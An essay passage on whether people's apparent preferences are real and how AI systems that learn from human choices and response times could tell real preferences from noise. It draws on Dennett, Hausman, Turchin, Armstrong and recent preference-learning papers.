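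| Choice | Share choosing the favourite | John's time | Time of someone weighing the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or sleep | 67% | 100 | 100 |
| Sleep or cats | 75% | 225 | 95 |
| Flowers or cats | 86% | 129 | 83 |

The other person chooses faster as the favourite's lead grows, while John takes more than twice as long to choose between sleep and cats as between flowers and sleep. But a different generator could run the drift-diffusion process itself, with a pull fixed in advance for each pair, and produce the same choices and response times as a person with preferences. Response times are behaviour too, so the observer would have to change what the options lead to and see whether the pull changed.

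### Timing people who train AI

Response times cost almost nothing to record, which makes them attractive to developers who train AI on people's comparisons. In the drift-diffusion model, the gap in value between two options is proportional to

(share choosing A − share choosing B) / average time

If two people both choose A over B 90 percent of the time, but one takes 1 second and the other takes 4, dividing the difference between the choice rates (0.9 − 0.1) by the response time gives 0.8 and 0.2. The first person's preference is four times as strong, provided that both need an equally strong leaning before they decide. This ratio is still useful when someone always chooses A, whereas the Boltzmann rule then gives an infinite gap in value between A and B.

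*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) trains a model to predict this kind of ratio. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times to choices clearly improved learning in tests on image preferences. It also proves that, with enough data, its method learns as fast as one that knows the true average response time for every question. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength, and notes that people judge one another this way, for example when bargaining.

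Response times are harder to interpret when people compare chatbot answers than when they compare pictures, because an annotator needs longer to read 600 words than 60 and may slow down for reasons unrelated to preference. Practice can also speed up responses. The students in Agranov and Ortoleva's study answered much faster when a hard pair of lotteries came up again immediately, though their preference had presumably not become stronger.

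Habits would cause the same error in these methods. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either will be fast and consistent, so the formula will assign her a stronger preference than it assigns a colleague who reads carefully and hesitates.

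## Whether apparent values are real, and what to learn from people if they are not

If an annotator always picks the longer response, an observer could make money betting on her choices, but she may not care which response is better. People could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she has a preference, because they have different ideas of what makes a preference real.

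### Values as useful descriptions

Turchin, who probably wrote the comment about simple John, later argued that human values don't exist as objects. A program written to maximise a utility function contains that function, and a good enough procedure would find it. Turchin thinks people contain no such function. Describing people as having values is useful, but the description depends on the observer, much as a mountain with several summits can count as one mountain or three.

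He points out that no region of the brain stores a list of values, and that values are hard to separate from the rest of the mind. A woman who says she likes poetry may write it daily or read it twice a year, and she may mean Homer or her boyfriend's verses. Filling in all such details would mean describing her whole mind. Values may also depend on outside limits. A fox in a henhouse kills every chicken because foxes never needed a reason to stop, and a person who wants more of something may not want a thousand times more.

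The lack of a brain region for values is weak evidence that people have none. No single neuron contains the rules of French, yet some people speak it and others don't. Turchin also cites the Stanford Prison Experiment, which shows little, and a finding that predictions of how someone will act in a new situation correlate with what they do at about 0.3 at best. But a person can have a strong and lasting tendency over many acts even if single acts are this hard to predict, as was the case with answers to survey questions.

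One commenter replied that an AI could manage without a theory of values in many cases, because nearly everybody would rather not be suddenly injured, lose someone they love, or be accused of something that would make all their friends hate them. Turchin answered that a full and safe list of such preferences would be hard to write. He also thinks a model that predicts 80 percent of choices is good enough for selling T-shirts, but not for deciding whether humanity should move its minds into computers. Both points seem right. These widely shared preferences don't settle most choices in life, but they matter most for an AI that might hurt somebody, and they don't depend on how anyone words the question.

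On Turchin's view, "John likes flowers" is a bad description rather than a false one. But if some descriptions of people are much better than others, something about the people must explain why.

### Patterns that survive noise

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but which help to predict how things move. Some equally well-defined points are useless, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost.

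His main example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which made five black squares. It also added random errors, from 1 percent of the dots in the clearest picture to 50 percent in the worst. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message might describe the squares and then list the exceptions. Dennett says that data contain a real pattern if some description is shorter than the full copy, whether or not anyone has found it. If p is the share of wrong dots, the best possible list of exceptions takes about

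900 × [−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)] bits

| Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Describing the squares slightly reduces each saving. The pattern therefore remains through a good deal of noise but disappears at 50 percent noise, even though the same program made that picture too.

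Dennett made another set of pictures without drawing squares. He scattered black dots around five centres, then repeatedly placed a small window on the picture at random and gave every dot inside it the colour of the majority, which produced fairly sharp edges. Likewise, a person could have clear preferences without a clear ranking anywhere in the brain. This is a good answer to Turchin's point about the missing region.

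Simple John's choices fail Dennett's test because no description of his tastes shortens the record of them, which takes about 475 bits for 300 choices. Weighted John's record, with odds of 60, 30 and 10, takes about 390 bits, so it contains a real pattern. But the odds alone explain why it is shorter. Adding that he likes flowers lengthens the description without improving its predictions, and makes them wrong once flowers give him a rash. Dennett's test can therefore show that weighted John's choices have a pattern without showing that the pattern is a desire.

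If John's generator is a short computer program, his behaviour has an extremely strong pattern by Dennett's test, though he still has no wishes. If the generator were truly random, the record of his behaviour would be impossible to shorten, but the type of behaviour could still be described briefly. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book by Dennett, points out that anyone who wants to model coin tossing can toss a coin.

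### Two observers who are both right

Dennett also argues that two people can find different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. Suppose Jones uses a simple rule that fails 33 percent of the time, and Brown uses a complicated one that fails 5 percent of the time. If each bets a pound at even odds on every prediction, Jones gains 34p per bet on average and Brown gains 90p. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones earns more.

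Now suppose Brown and Jones are predicting what a woman called Ella will do. Their accounts of what she believes and wants mostly agree, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's doesn't. If she does, Jones can call his failure noise, as Brown did when Ella ordered a dinner he hadn't expected. Dennett thinks that both accounts may predict well in the long run, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them true. This is hard to accept for anyone who has to look after Ella, because a count of successful predictions gives her death no more weight than her dinner.

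McAllister (2026) objects in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that Dennett's tests can't separate real patterns from false ones. Any data can be split into any pattern plus noise. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the same sea-level measurements. The surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise that accompanies it, so with different noise a meaningless pattern could do better than a real one. McAllister thinks prediction doesn't help either, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still there, with more noise. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

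By that reasoning, John's record really contains a love of flowers, a hatred of flowers and a passion for Portuguese, so it couldn't guide anyone trying to please him. McAllister's conclusion doesn't follow, though he is right that the tests depend on the noise. Something in the world caused the data as a whole, but it needn't have caused each part of every possible split. A £7 bill could be £3 plus £4, or £100 less a £93 discount, but the shop may have calculated it in only one of these ways. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse proposes a stricter criterion than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern. He argues that a short program can do this when the pattern is clearly present. John's generator would probably fail, because any love of flowers found in it would have to come from the interpreter.

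### Predicting people and pleasing them

Dennett's *intentional stance* means treating something as a rational agent to predict it. Armstrong also sees preferences as an observer's interpretation, but one made to satisfy people. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he explains that preferences feel like facts because people understand one another through empathy, which evolved alongside their own goals. An AI without empathy could predict everyone perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they were fully rational.

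A commenter called Veedrac replied by comparing preferences to temperature. Fire is hotter than ice whether a scale gives hotter things higher or lower numbers. Likewise, he said, it is a fact that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, whatever numbers a theory assigns. Armstrong answered that an outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in people, and that preferences in a subjective sense were enough for his project.

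The comparison works for temperature because heat flows from fire to ice whichever scale we use. Veedrac needs something in a person that also stays the same under every interpretation. The obvious candidate is how agony feels. If feelings settle the question, a preference must be more than a pattern in behaviour.

### Choices and states of mind

Many economists have tried to keep feelings out of their account of preference. Under the strict revealed preference approach, preferring flowers to sleep just means choosing flowers over sleep. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) argues that Dennett's intentional stance offers the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics.

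The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees with the strict form in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He defines a preference as a state of mind in which someone has compared the options in every respect that matters to them. He argues that preferences cause choices only together with beliefs, so choices alone can't define them. Romeo chooses death because he mistakenly believes Juliet is dead, but he doesn't prefer death to life with her.

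Johanna Thoma answers this kind of argument in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them. Romeo thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and his choice reveals which of those he preferred. Beliefs then help define the options, but a preference is still a pattern of choice.

Amartya Sen had raised a different difficulty in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he argued that people sometimes do what they think they ought to do even when something else would suit them better. His *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but takes nothing when only one is left. Her choices seem inconsistent, but she is only being polite. Thoma's approach can treat taking the last apple as a different option from taking one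 and leaving another for somebody else. But an economist needs some idea of the guest's reasons to know that this difference matters to her. If any difference were allowed to count, nobody could ever be inconsistent, because even John's choices could be explained as a preference for cats on Wednesdays.

If choosing flowers most often counts as preferring them, weighted John prefers flowers. On Hausman's view he has no preference, which is the better answer for someone who wants to make him happy. Hausman's view is hard to apply in practice, because states of mind are hard to observe and people can give reasons for choices they never made. It may also imply that people have very few preferences, if they seldom compare their options in every respect before choosing.

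### What is left after removing the errors

Economists trying to help people who make mistakes often ask what those people would choose with full information, perfect attention and complete self-control. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticise this approach because they think it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

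They discuss a cafeteria where customers are more likely to take cake if it is at the front of the display. A customer who reasons perfectly and knows everything about cake may still feel more like eating it when it is the first thing she sees. That isn't a mistake in reasoning, so removing all her mistakes won't show whether she really prefers cake or fruit. Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This is true of the coffee drinker who picks up the wrong tin, because she will agree it was the wrong one, but it doesn't help with the cake. With John, the method removes everything, since no amount of information would change what the generator picks.

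Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), where he argues that the brain makes up beliefs and desires as it needs them and has no hidden store of them. Readers can argue about whether Anna Karenina really wanted to die, but Tolstoy's words don't settle it and there is nothing else to consult. Chater thinks the same would be true if Anna were a real person who had survived, because her own explanation would be only one more interpretation.

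Part of Chater's evidence is that people defend choices they never made, but later experiments suggest that many of them had noticed that their choice had been swapped for another. His theory also has to explain why people are often consistent for years. Chater's answer is that they draw on precedent when they improvise, so their new choices resemble their old ones. But if precedents lead a woman to choose flowers again and again, and to find another route when the garden gate is locked, she has a preference in the sense used here. Chater may be right that nothing lies hidden beneath it, but people who improvise from precedent would still differ from simple John, whose generator ignores everything he has done before.

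### Feelings as evidence

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell agree that values are not objects, but they think people can still be wrong about them. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), they imagine a television showing a computer-generated object. The object exists only on the screen, but a viewer can discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. They call it "a thing" to the extent that the pictures are easier to describe as views of one object. Harry Potter is a thing in the same way. In the analogy, values correspond to the object, and the brain's reward signals correspond to the television screen.

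A man might think he wants power, then be surprised to feel squeamish about hurting others to get it. If he would have felt the same at any time, he has learned something about his values. If a person's reward signals change over a long period, as they may with age or pregnancy, the person's values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a fault in the signals, much as a viewer would blame the television if half the screen turned blue. They accept that the sceptic is right if assuming consistent values makes a person's reward signals no easier to describe, but they don't report any measurements that would settle this.

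It is also unclear who decides what counts as a fault in the television. One commenter pointed out that some people who enjoy a drug say they like it and plan to take it again, while others say it is hijacking them. Another commenter mentioned rats that dislike salt until their bodies lack it. One could say that their values change, or that they always value a healthy balance of salt. The reply under the post was that the shorter description is right. That may work for the rats, but both groups of drug users could give equally short descriptions of the same signals.

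This view could lead to a different conclusion about John from all the others. Suppose his generator still picks his acts, but he feels happy among flowers and miserable after killing a cat. He would then have values that never influence what he does, and he would need help more than almost anyone. An observer who recorded only his choices would conclude that he wanted nothing. In the original story John has no values, so this is a different man, but the records of their choices would be identical.

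### Four ways to learn from people

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong returned to his plan to use explicit normative assumptions to combine a person's contradictory wants into one goal. He would start with the comparisons people make between imagined situations, such as drinking coffee or tea.

Turchin objected that he has no picture of the coffee or the tea until somebody asks. He might then imagine a large coffee and a small tea, and different wording might make him imagine the opposite. He also worried that an AI would need dangerous powers, such as reading brains in detail, before it had learned what people wanted. Armstrong replied that a person's general tastes, and their views about how to make such choices, would often settle the choice anyway. But if the preference is only noise, it may still get a weight and become part of the AI's permanent goal. Asking several times would expose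 simple John's choice as random, but not that of a John whose random choice is heavily weighted towards one option.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected could agree on. A pharmacist doesn't need to know a customer's utility function to refuse to sell a lethal dose. Similarly, Turchin would rather an AI obeyed shared norms and brought him tea without killing his cat than acted on a theory of his utility function. Under such standards, a preference that is only noise does little damage. For example, an AI wouldn't help John kill cats, whether or not he really wants to. The risk is greater for someone with a real but unusual wish that the standards don't allow for. The standards may also be bad. Turchin says that ideologies use values to control people, and they can use norms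 as well.

Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, suggests protecting people's opportunities. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people benefit from being able to get whatever they might want, even if they want different things at different times. Nobody then has to decide which wants are real. But opportunities help only people who can use them. Suppose a fourth gate in John's garden leads over a cliff. Someone who wants to live will never use it, but simple John will walk through it one day in four. Real people may be in similar danger when they choose pensions or loans they don't understand.

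Turchin's own list includes limiting what an AI can do, isolating it from the outside world, and making complete models of human brains. He also suggests relying on commands and passing wants. He can tell from his cat's miaow whether she wants food or an open door, without any theory of what she values. If a command was only noise, obeying it may do no more harm than making an unwanted cup of tea. But John may command the AI to kill a cat, so obedience needs limits that come from norms or values. Confining an AI reduces the damage it can do but doesn't determine whom it should help or how. A perfect model of John's brain would predict what he does next, but the observer would still have to interpret it.

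### Serving noise and ignoring a wish

Suppose there is a probability q that an apparent preference is real, that satisfying it is worth b to the person if it is, and that doing so costs c. If money is a fair measure of both, it is worth serving the preference when

q × b > c

An AI needs stronger evidence that a preference is real before acting on some preferences than on others. If coffee is worth £2 more than tea to someone who really prefers it, and costs 10p more to make, a 5 percent chance that the preference is real is enough, so the AI should not wait for proof before making coffee. If moving to the country is worth £25,000 to someone who really wants it and costs £20,000, the chance has to be at least 80 percent.

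Serving a preference that simple John doesn't really have leaves him no worse off, because he would be no happier with anything else. The harm falls on other people and animals. When a real preference goes unserved, the person who holds it is harmed. She will usually complain or try to get what she wants another way, which is evidence that the preference was real. An AI that has already decided her wishes are noise may dismiss her complaints as noise too, and would then never discover its mistake.

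Random answers can also outweigh real wishes when many people decide together. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is choosing between a clinic and a flower meadow. Of the 300 who care, 200 want the clinic and 100 want the meadow. The other 700 answer at random. If those 700 are equally likely to pick either, the meadow has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. But if the wording of the question leads 60 percent of them to pick the meadow, it will win by 520 votes to 480 on average, even though most of the people who care want the clinic.

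The harm done by treating random choices as preferences also depends on what happens to the other options. An AI that brings weighted John flowers every morning wastes some flowers. If it digs up the hammock to plant more, it is acting on a guess about his tastes in a way that is hard to reverse, and the same guess could ruin the life of someone who likes flowers but needs sleep. Where the evidence is weak, it is therefore safer to serve an apparent preference in small amounts, keep the alternatives available and see whether the person uses them. Even this can change what real people want, because they come to like what they have chosen and to repeat what they have done. After a year of flowers, a woman who had no preference at the start may miss them when they stop.
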